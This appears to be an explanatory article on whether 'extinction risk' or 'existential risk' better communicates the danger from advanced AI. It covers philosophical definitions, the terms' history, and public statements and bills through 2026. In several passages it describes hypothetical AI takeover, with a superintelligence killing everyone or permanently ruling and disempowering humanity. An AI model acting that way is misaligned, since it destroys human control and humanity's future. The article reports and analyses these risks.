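# "Extinction risk" or "existential risk": which term better communicates the danger from advanced AI?

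## What is the difference between an existential risk and an extinction risk?

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity will die out. An existential risk is a risk of any event that would destroy all or most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious example, but a permanent tyranny could also do this while leaving many people alive. People who warn about advanced AI have mostly used the broader term, which insiders shorten to "x-risk", though some of them now think "extinction risk" is the better term to use with the public.

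Suppose a campaigner is writing a leaflet about AI for people who have never thought much about it, and the headline has room for only one of the two terms. The campaigner wants the headline to be both clear and true. Because the terms cover different outcomes, the choice depends partly on what the campaigner thinks AI might do.

Developers might build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, before they know how to give it the right goals. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave an early example in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. This could happen without malice if the system had a badly chosen goal and was too intelligent for anyone to stop. An existential catastrophe could also leave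 people alive but subdued. The *Existential risk* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work, gives both extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples. Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes a "decisive" path, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which gradual harms add up to the same result.

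### How Bostrom and Ord define the term

Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies risks by scope and intensity. The scope can be personal, local or global. People can recover from an endurable harm or find some way of coping with it, while a terminal harm annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom reserves "existential risk" for risks that are both global and terminal. He formally defines it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

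A "terminal" harm here need not be fatal. Bostrom's examples of terminal harms to a single person include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, and the second half of the definition covers the equivalent for a whole civilisation. By the same logic, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be "extremely horrible" but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, complains that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". The bar is certainly high, but it depends more on permanence than on the number of dead, so the same Reich would meet it if humanity could never get rid of it.

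The paper sorts existential risks into four classes, only one of which, the "bang", is defined as sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, the far more capable form of life that technology might make possible. In a "shriek", humanity reaches only a very narrow and disappointing version of posthumanity. A "whimper" is a slow and irreversible drift away from everything people value. Bostrom classifies a badly programmed superintelligence as a bang.

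By 2013 the wording had changed. *Existential Risks FAQ* (Bostrom, 2013) calls a risk existential if it could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could bring about the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" makes explicit a value judgement that was implicit in the 2002 definition. The journal version from the same year specifies "premature" extinction, and the FAQ explains that extinction after humanity had fully realised its potential would not be a catastrophe. The FAQ also says that "humanity" does not mean the biological species. If people evolved into something else, or merged with intelligent machines, that would not by itself be a catastrophe, though it might be if the new beings lived far worse lives.

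The leaflet's readers would probably be startled to learn that, in the same FAQ, Bostrom counts the permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could not fulfil its potential without it. Under this definition, halting all advanced technology for ever would be an existential catastrophe, even if campaigners wanted the halt in order to prevent a different one.

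The shortest definition, now a very common one, comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The wording no longer mentions extinction separately because extinction would also destroy that potential. Ord leaves vague how much potential must be lost in other cases, saying only that very little remains afterwards. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes that passage and suggests "the vast majority" of humanity's potential as a clearer phrase, since some readers will take "destruction" to mean complete destruction.

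American law uses the term differently. In a part that Congress enacted in 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and doesn't mention lost potential. The research organisation RAND's report in response to that act follows the same usage (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). A US official and a philosopher can therefore mean different sets of outcomes by "existential risk", and in the official's sense it means the same as "extinction risk".

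### Two tyrannies that test the definitions

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tested three definitions of an existential catastrophe on two hypothetical cases.

In Example A, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. Nobody can escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and the last humans die. In Example B, a totalitarian regime also takes over the Earth, but humanity has a slight chance of escaping.

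The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". Cotton-Barratt and Ord like this crisp definition enough to recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it will do. But under this definition, the existential catastrophe in Example A is the volcano. That seems wrong, because the worst of the damage came thousands of years earlier, when the regime locked itself in and humanity's extinction became only a matter of time. Example B contains no existential catastrophe under this definition, as long as people go on having descendants.

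Bostrom's 2013 definition, which is based on lost potential, works better for Example A. The takeover permanently destroyed humanity's potential, so the takeover was the catastrophe. The definition works less well for Example B. If a slight chance of escape remains, the loss is perhaps not permanent, and the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, even though people have all the same reasons to prevent it. If the takeover does count and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss was temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute the problem to treating potential as all or nothing, when a takeover can remove most of it and leave some.

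Under their own definition, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average of how good each possible future would be, weighted by its probability. In Example B, suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 5 per cent. Setting every other danger aside, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. If the regime then closes off the last way out, expected value falls from 5 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this would be a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value climbs back towards 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

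The expected-value definition also classifies the takeover in Example A as the existential catastrophe. But if life under the regime had even a little value, the volcano destroyed all the value that remained. By the reasoning that yields two catastrophes in Example B, the volcano should then count as one too.

These are unusual cases, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that all three definitions will give the same result much of the time. An asteroid that kills everyone counts under all of them. The definitions start to differ on outcomes that people survive, which include much of what researchers fear from AI.

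### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Ord divides existential catastrophes into three kinds, according to the permanent state in which they leave the world. Extinction leaves a world without humans. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but civilisation is lost and never returns. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation remains intact, "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

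Few catastrophes count as existential, because the damage must be unrecoverable. Ord excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be, because humanity might recover from them. A nuclear war that reduced the survivors to subsistence farming would not be an existential catastrophe if industry and science returned after three centuries, but it would be if they never returned. People living through the first decades might be unable to tell whether they would.

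Dystopia is the loosest of the three kinds and includes worlds that their inhabitants might not mind. Convergence Analysis quotes examples from Ord's book, such as a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, a world that never recognises some serious injustice, and one in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. Even a world that stayed as it is now could qualify, if humanity's potential is much greater than its present state. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate a child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the choice may have made a catastrophic outcome years later unavoidable.

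### The risk, the catastrophe and the global catastrophe

A risk is the chance of a catastrophe, not the catastrophe itself, but writers on the subject still confuse the two. In a biosecurity paper cited by Convergence Analysis, Millett and Snyder-Beattie give each pandemic of a certain type a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, the figure makes little sense, because any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small. They presumably meant the chance of causing extinction.

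A risk can also be real even if the catastrophe turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still classes the test as the first human-made existential risk, because people have to act on the probabilities they have at the time. On this view, calling AI an existential risk, in the leaflet or elsewhere, does not require predicting a catastrophe.

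"Global catastrophic risk" is a broader and looser term for any risk of serious harm on a world scale. Humanity would recover from most of these harms. The U.S. Code applies the term to events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, written for the Global Priorities Project by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), sets a numerical threshold, quoted by Gizmodo, of the death of about a tenth of the world's population or something of comparable impact. Today that would be more than 800 million people, several times the death toll of the Second World War. Losing that many people would still fall far short of an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

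A global catastrophe would have to get much worse to cause extinction. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide the path to extinction into three stages: something starts to cause damage, the damage grows to a global scale, and then it reaches everyone. Humanity has some defence at each stage, and most dangers fail to get past all of them. A pandemic might pass through the first two stages and still miss the people on remote islands, whereas a hostile superintelligence could search for them.

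### What philosophers still dispute

No definition of existential catastrophe is generally accepted. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) surveyed the proposed definitions and found a problem with nearly every one.

If any extinction of the human species is an existential catastrophe, then one is certain to happen, because nobody can survive the eventual running down of the universe. The definition therefore has to say "premature" extinction. The word "species" is also a problem. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes a case in which natural selection slowly turns humans into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but it is hard to see why that would be bad. After fixing these problems, Greaves arrives at the premature extinction of "Earth-originating,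 intelligent, sentient life", which still excludes every disaster that leaves people alive.

Greaves allows that if AI wiped out humanity and then created large numbers of other beings with good lives, this need not be an existential catastrophe. Human extinction and existential catastrophe can therefore each occur without the other. Few readers are likely to be consoled by the prospect of AI replacing humanity with other beings, even if those beings had good lives.

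"Potential" has problems of its own. If it means the best future that is still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow has destroyed none of it, since the best future is still possible, just very unlikely. Greaves thinks the dictatorship should obviously count, and concludes that "potential" is useful only when it amounts to expected value under another name. The test then looks like this:

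*before* − *after* > α × (*before* − *extinct*)

Here *before* is the expected value of the future without the event, *after* is its expected value given the event, and *extinct* is what it would be if humanity died out at once and painlessly. The right-hand side is based on the loss from extinction, and α is the fraction of that loss an event must exceed to count as an existential catastrophe. On the made-up scale used earlier, a free future is worth 100 and both extinction and the dictatorship are worth 0. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow lowers the expected value by 99 points and easily qualifies. One with a 30 per cent chance lowers it by 70 points, which is enough if α is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent. Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent but that 50 per cent would also be reasonable, so two people could accept the same definition and the same forecast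 and still disagree about whether this regime was an existential catastrophe.

They could disagree about the probabilities as well. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else has good reason to hope. When they learn the secret, they expect a much worse future, and a careless version of the test would call the discovery itself a catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by asking what an event would cause, not what it would reveal, so the takeover counts as the cause of the loss and the discovery only as bad news about it.

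Counting extinction as an existential risk assumes that it would be enormously bad. Some philosophers deny this, and no choice of wording can settle that moral dispute. Some doubt that it is bad for people never to be born, some give far more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness, and some think other animals would be better off without humans. They might still regard a permanent worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe, so they could use the term "existential risk" even though they reject its most famous example.

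Greaves ends by allowing "significant room for reasonable difference" over the definition, so long as writers make clear which one they are using. In a footnote, Greaves notes that some readers may object to the word "existential" because many of these disasters have nothing obvious to do with whether anything exists. Greaves has some sympathy with this objection but keeps the word for continuity with earlier work.

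For campaigners, most of these details matter less than which outcomes each term covers. The table uses Ord's definition of "existential catastrophe". Under the US statute's definition, the answers in that column would be the same as those for extinction.

| Outcome | Human extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
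| AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes, though Greaves allows an exception if the AI creates many beings with good lives | Yes |
| AI rules over survivors | No | Yes, if its rule is permanent and leaves humanity little of its potential | Yes |
| Permanent human tyranny over the whole world | No | Yes | Yes |
| A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity | No | No, if civilisation can recover | Yes |

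## How did "existential risk" become the usual term, and who says "extinction" instead?

"Extinction" is the older word in this debate. The philosopher John Leslie used it in the subtitle of his 1996 book, *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*. About five years later, Bostrom was still introducing "existential risk" as a new term. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, which is best known for promoting nanotechnology, Bostrom offered readers a draft about "what I call 'existential risks'". The draft had grown out of a talk at one of the institute's gatherings.

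Bostrom, then in the philosophy department at Yale, published the finished paper in March 2002. He put "existential risks" in the title and "human extinction" in the subtitle, *Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards*. Headline writers chose "extinction". The Foresight notice used "human extinction" in its headline, and ten years later *The Atlantic* titled an interview with Bostrom "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction". In that interview, Andersen (2012) asked how people might bring about "our own extinction". Bostrom answered with "the biggest existential risks", and soon had to add that "there are also existential risks that are not extinction risks".

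### From Oxford and Cambridge to AI

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it was the main centre for research on existential risk until it closed in 2024. The institute ran a website called *Existential Risk*, built around Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. In 2012, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

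The word "existential" later spread to a branch of AI research called "AI existential safety". Burden et al. (2023) trace its history in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* and define it as preventing AI from posing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". They include other disasters but still measure them against extinction.

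Outside universities, the term spread mainly through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to believe that protecting the long-term future mattered more than almost anything else. A term about lost potential suited that belief better than a term about deaths. But Open Philanthropy, for years the movement's largest funder, called its programme "global catastrophic risks".

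Two books then linked the term to AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could decide humanity's fate, and repeated the definition of existential risk in a chapter on whether doom is the default outcome. A few months later, Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is subtitled *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*. Ord guessed that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was about one in six, and that the chance of one caused by AI that does not share human values was about one in ten, far higher than for any other single danger.

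Musk said "existential threat" instead of Bostrom's "existential risk." People already used Musk's phrase for a danger to a country or a company, so listeners could understand it without knowing any philosophy. Journalists and politicians later used this version most.

### "AI safety" as a euphemism

Computer scientists who worried about extinction often avoided both terms. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed this in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He recalls that "AI safety" became a respectable topic around 2015 and 2016, and that people who cared about extinction then used the term "as a euphemism for preventing human extinction risk".

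Critch suggests reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and others, while pretending that existential risk is a ridiculous idea. The paper still makes perfect sense, because it can be read as being about things like robots that knock over vases. Researchers could therefore work on its problems and cite it whatever they thought about existential risk.

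The euphemism caused confusion later. Critch had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", even though it stops cars from crashing. Still, Critch was not sure that the euphemism had been a mistake, because before 2018 computer scientists found it hard to discuss any bad outcome of their work. Critch guessed that by 2020 at least 30 per cent of the people one might meet at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would grant that AI could destroy or replace humanity, or at least that anything might happen, compared with roughly zero per cent six years earlier.

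David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 research agenda with Critch, remembers the period in much the same way. Krueger, now a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, later testified to Canadian parliamentarians that the risk of extinction from AI had been "a taboo topic" for most of Krueger's career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. In the blog post *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger describes the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make the worry about extinction legitimate by bundling it with ordinary engineering problems. The effort worked, but it diluted the term. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI safety institute, the other research director was happy to be called an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Krueger writes that people had popularised the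 longer phrase to fight this dilution. Critch and Krueger are collaborators looking back on the same small community, so their accounts are not fully independent, but nothing in the public record obviously contradicts them.

In the interview, Critch uses "existential risk" to mean only human extinction, and acknowledges that Bostrom uses it differently. People argue much more about whether a permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction than about what extinction is. Computer scientists also have what Critch calls an "allergy" to anything vague, so it helps to ask a question as simple as "are humans there or not?" Critch proposed "societal scale risk" for other very large dangers, whether or not they are as bad as extinction.

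### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a statement of a single sentence. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks".

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two purposes above the sentence itself. The first is to open up discussion, since people can find it "difficult to voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks". The second is to create common knowledge of how many experts share those concerns, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A public list of names can do this better than private conversations.

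Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, headed the list of signatories. The heads of three leading AI companies signed too: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later argued that an existential catastrophe could also build up gradually, signed as well. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta had signed.

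*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the organisers kept the statement to 22 words to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or about what to do. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the *New York Times*, because that "dilutes the message". Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published a longer letter demanding a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them came from the leading AI companies. The Center's statement made no such specific demand. The Center first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed. By the day of release, more than 350 executives, researchers and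 engineers in the field had signed it.

The signatories' short statement also left out what the risks were, how severe they judged them to be, how to reduce them and who should be responsible for doing so, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* observed. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign alongside someone who put it at one in two.

Nobody involved seems to have publicly explained why the sentence uses "extinction" rather than "existential risk". The Center explains on its page why it wanted a statement, and Hendrycks explained why it was short. Krueger, the closest thing to a first-hand witness, told the Canadian parliamentarians "I initiated a statement" but did not discuss the choice of word.

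If the purpose was to break a taboo, that may explain why the sentence used the word people were afraid to say instead of a euphemism. The wording also matches the vocabulary that Critch had recommended three years earlier in a paper co-authored with Krueger, with "extinction" for the end of the species and "societal-scale risks" for the rest. That may be a coincidence, since the Center describes its own mission as "reducing societal-scale risk" and could have taken the phrase from there. In the press release, Hendrycks makes the same distinction. He lists "disempowerment" with misinformation and malicious use among the *immediate* risks of AI, and treats a threat to human existence as a separate matter for the future. Philosophers who follow Bostrom would instead group permanent disempowerment with extinction.

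### What the newspapers did with the word

The Center headlined its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and the *New York Times*, DW and *Business Insider* kept the word "extinction" in their headlines. The *Business Insider* article, *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* (Gendron, 2023), attributed the claim to the heads of the three companies.

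The older term still appeared in the text below the headlines. Roose began by reporting that the technology "might one day pose an existential threat to humanity". A photo caption in Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event* describes Altman as signing a statement "that AI poses an existential threat to humanity", though that phrase isn't in the statement. Hendrycks used both terms when he told Raasch, who wrote the story, that countries shared "existential risk and the risk of extinction". *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a sceptical reply from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, quoted the sentence about extinction. Most of these writers evidently treated the two terms as synonyms.

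The idea was already public when the statement came out. That same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that 2023 was already the year in which extinction risk from AI "went mainstream", though they doubted that it should be a priority. They mentioned that the British prime minister's office had invoked it and that it had appeared in a White House document on AI strategy. The statement added a list of signatories that made the word "extinction" hard to dismiss as the language of cranks, and a sentence short enough for pollsters to put to the public.

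### The words people used in 2025 and 2026

Later campaigns treated extinction as one danger among several. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The demand mentions neither extinction nor existential risk. The preamble's concerns run from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" through lost freedom, dignity and control to "even potential human extinction". The organisers put extinction last, after "even", which made room for people who would sign because they worried about jobs or civil liberties. The first signatories included the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the Obama adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter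 #65* later reported that over 50,000 people had signed.

Some supporters still emphasized extinction. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described superintelligence as a technology that, according to its developers, has "a significant chance to cause human extinction". The Daily Beast also used the word in its headline, *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

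A month before that statement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title uses neither term. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", which describes extinction in plain words. When Soares appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, the episode notes described this claim as "potential human extinction".

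The subject reached a far larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon, saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports both remarks and explains the insider slang "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. "Doom" here is at least as broad as "existential", but Axios chose "extinction" for the headline.

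The same article quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expected that if people built superintelligence without better methods, "we will permanently lose control of it", and added that "most people could die". This is not quite a prediction of extinction, since some people would survive, but a permanent loss of control could still be an existential catastrophe.

Heads of the AI companies have been less blunt in their own words than in the sentence they signed. In May 2023, about two weeks before the statement, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence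 becomes relative to people", with proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. In the lines Phillips quotes, they name no catastrophe. These are only a few remarks by people who have given hundreds of interviews, but they suggest that company heads find it easier to sign someone else's sentence about extinction than to raise the subject themselves.

### How lawmakers put it

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, became the best-known American politician to campaign on the issue in 2026, and he changed the terms he used several times that year. His draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* from March (Sanders, 2026) would have halted the construction of AI data centres. Its findings refer to "catastrophic consequences" and quote Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will "wipe us out". One of its conditions for lifting the moratorium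 is a law to stop AI products from threatening "the future of humanity". The draft contains neither "extinction" nor "existential", but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, quotes a description of the bill that includes "existential risks".

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act followed in September. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September, Sanders warned of "potentially cataclysmic results", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes in the ban any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their release also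 mentioned destruction, referring to AI that could "destroy or disempower humanity", as reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

This wording covers an outcome that people survive, which the definition of "existential risk" in the US Code does not. Congress used Bostrom's term in 2022, but Sanders and Casar came closer to his idea without it. Sanders did call AI "an existential threat to humanity" in the same release, but as a slogan and not as part of the definition. Casar said that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people". Only Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who supported the bill in a personal capacity, used the philosophers' exact phrase. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most likely outcome of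 the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

On 2 December 2026 Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes Sanders warning that AI might "threaten the very existence of humanity" and "potentially wipe out all of humanity". On social media that day, Sanders wrote that the creators of AI saw a significant chance of it "eliminating our species". The word "extinction" came from the experts. The Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that the speech again cited Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent, this time as the chance of human extinction within a few decades.

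### Which term prevails where

"Existential risk" is the standard term in research on the subject and in the effective altruism community. It appears in the name of the Cambridge centre and in the titles of the works that newcomers read first. "Extinction" is more common in brief public messages, such as headlines and one-sentence statements. In the body of news stories, reporters often write "existential threat" to mean extinction. Politicians mostly prefer verbs such as "kill" and "wipe out", and the sponsors of the one bill that had to define the danger chose "destroy or disempower". These observations come from prominent examples, most of them American, and a count of words across thousands of articles might give a different result.

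The organisations behind the two best-known statements use neither term for their work as a whole. The Center for AI Safety writes of "societal-scale risk", and the Future of Life Institute writes of "extreme large-scale risks".

Individuals also change terms depending on their audience. Krueger writes "AI x-safety" on the blog, for readers who know the field, and explains that an existential risk could "destroy the world, or specifically, cause human extinction". Krueger said "human extinction" throughout when speaking to the Canadian parliamentarians. Krueger (2026), *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January essay for a general audience, also uses "extinction" in its title. A campaigner who put "extinction risk" on a leaflet would be following what some insiders already do when they address people outside the field.

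## Why do some argue for saying "extinction risk"?

People who favor "extinction risk" in campaign leaflets argue that more readers will understand it, that writers often mean extinction anyway, and that people with very different moral views can agree extinction would be terrible. Few of them want to get rid of the term "existential risk", and several use it in their own research.

### More readers will understand it

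In a short 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt and Ord called "existential risk" "a piece of jargon" and thought that "extinction risk" would be "clear to everyone". They recommended "extinction risk" only where it would work, and kept the broader term, "existential risk", for more unusual cases. Ord later used the broader term in *The Precipice*.

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide for the public, gives much the same advice. The Center worries that specialist terms might alienate newcomers, and suggests "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" instead of "existential risk". These substitutes differ in meaning, since a permanent dictatorship could be a worst-case outcome without killing everyone. The Center's website also now titles the 2023 statement *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. But another version of the guide, *How to Talk About AI Safety*, still uses the older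 vocabulary. It warns that "x-risk" can confuse newcomers, then ends by calling mismanaged superintelligence a possible "existential threat".

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A public warning should use words that its readers already understand.
2. Many readers do not understand "existential risk", or take it to mean something else.
3. Nearly everyone understands "extinction".
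4. Therefore, a public warning should say "extinction risk".

One could object to the first premise on the grounds that readers can learn new words. *3 suggestions about jargon in EA* (Aird, 2020), a post for effective altruists, recommends adding a brief explanation or a link when a specialist term first appears. A commenter replied that jargon also helps people show that they belong to a group, and that an unrequested explanation can make someone feel like an outsider. That may be true at a conference, but strangers reading a leaflet don't need to show that they belong to a group. However, a headline has no room for an explanation, and many people will read only the headline.

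Dictionaries and newspapers give some support to the claim that "existential" is confusing. Merriam-Webster first defines *existential* as "of, relating to, or affirming existence", with the example "the existential threat of climate change". But it also gives the meaning "existentialist", as in "an existential novel". Existentialism is a philosophical movement that emphasises each person's freedom and responsibility to decide what to become. A reader who knows the word from existentialism might expect an "existential risk" to have something to do with the meaning of life.

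Specialists have noticed that "existential" can be confused with existentialism. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) has to explain near the start that the word refers to existence, not existentialism. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) acknowledges the same overlap in a footnote, but Cremer and Kemp find it difficult to give up a word that their field relies on so heavily.

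Most people probably know the word "existential" from the phrase "existential crisis", a period of anxious doubt about one's identity or purpose. *From existential threats to existential choices* (2019), Dictionary.com's announcement of "existential" as its Word of the Year, illustrates the word with Forky, a plastic spork in *Toy Story 4* that believes it is rubbish. Grammarphobia's *An existential question* (2015) mentions a report that the singer Miley Cyrus had an existential crisis when she saw a photograph of her teenage self. One of Merriam-Webster's examples from April 2026 is a food magazine's remark that Tax Day brings "a mild existential crisis".

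Journalists also apply "existential" to institutions. Oxford University Press' *Can a word have an existential crisis?* (2024) lists *New York Times* headlines about the existential crises of baseball, law schools, the Republican Party and Iowa, and points out that nobody expects Iowa to cease to exist. Mark Zuckerberg used the word for a proposal to break up Facebook, and Dictionary.com's entry for it quotes an article asking whether Britain's Conservatives were "facing an existential threat" from a rival party. An example in Merriam-Webster is particularly awkward for campaigners warning about AI, because it links the word to AI but describes one man's difficulties in running a company. In April 2026, *Fortune* wrote that the chief executive Josh D'Amaro had to navigate "his own existential crisis", brought about by artificial intelligence.

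Searches on Dictionary.com are also some evidence that people were unsure what "existential" meant. Searches for the word rose by 179 per cent in February 2019, when Bernie Sanders called climate change "an existential crisis", and by over 1,000 per cent in June, when Joe Biden called Donald Trump "literally an existential threat to America". People often look up a word because they are not sure what it means, but they may also look up one they roughly know, and the percentages don't show how many people searched.

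However, "existential threat" is now ordinary English. Dictionary.com dates the phrase's spread to the 1960s to 1980s, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, with a further rise in the 1990s and early 2000s. Someone who reads that AI poses "an existential threat to humanity" is also unlikely to think of Sartre, because the context makes the meaning clear. The Oxford University Press article, written by a linguist, treats the word's changes in meaning as natural and no cause for concern.

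This reply works better for "existential threat to humanity" than for "existential risk" on its own. Even when readers aren't confused, they may take the words too lightly. According to Grammarphobia, many people use "existential" just to add urgency or emphasis. A reader who has seen it applied to football, law schools and Iowa could reasonably think a campaigner is warning that AI will cause serious trouble, when the campaigner means that everyone might die. None of Merriam-Webster's definitions of the word mentions humanity's long-term potential. The most relevant one mentions existence, which would lead a reader to think of extinction.

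"Extinction" may be less clear than its supporters believe. Torres argues that "human extinction" has several meanings. Most people take it to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, but many futurists also count our successors as human, even if they are machines. Two people could therefore both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve the species and the other would be happy to see machines replace it.

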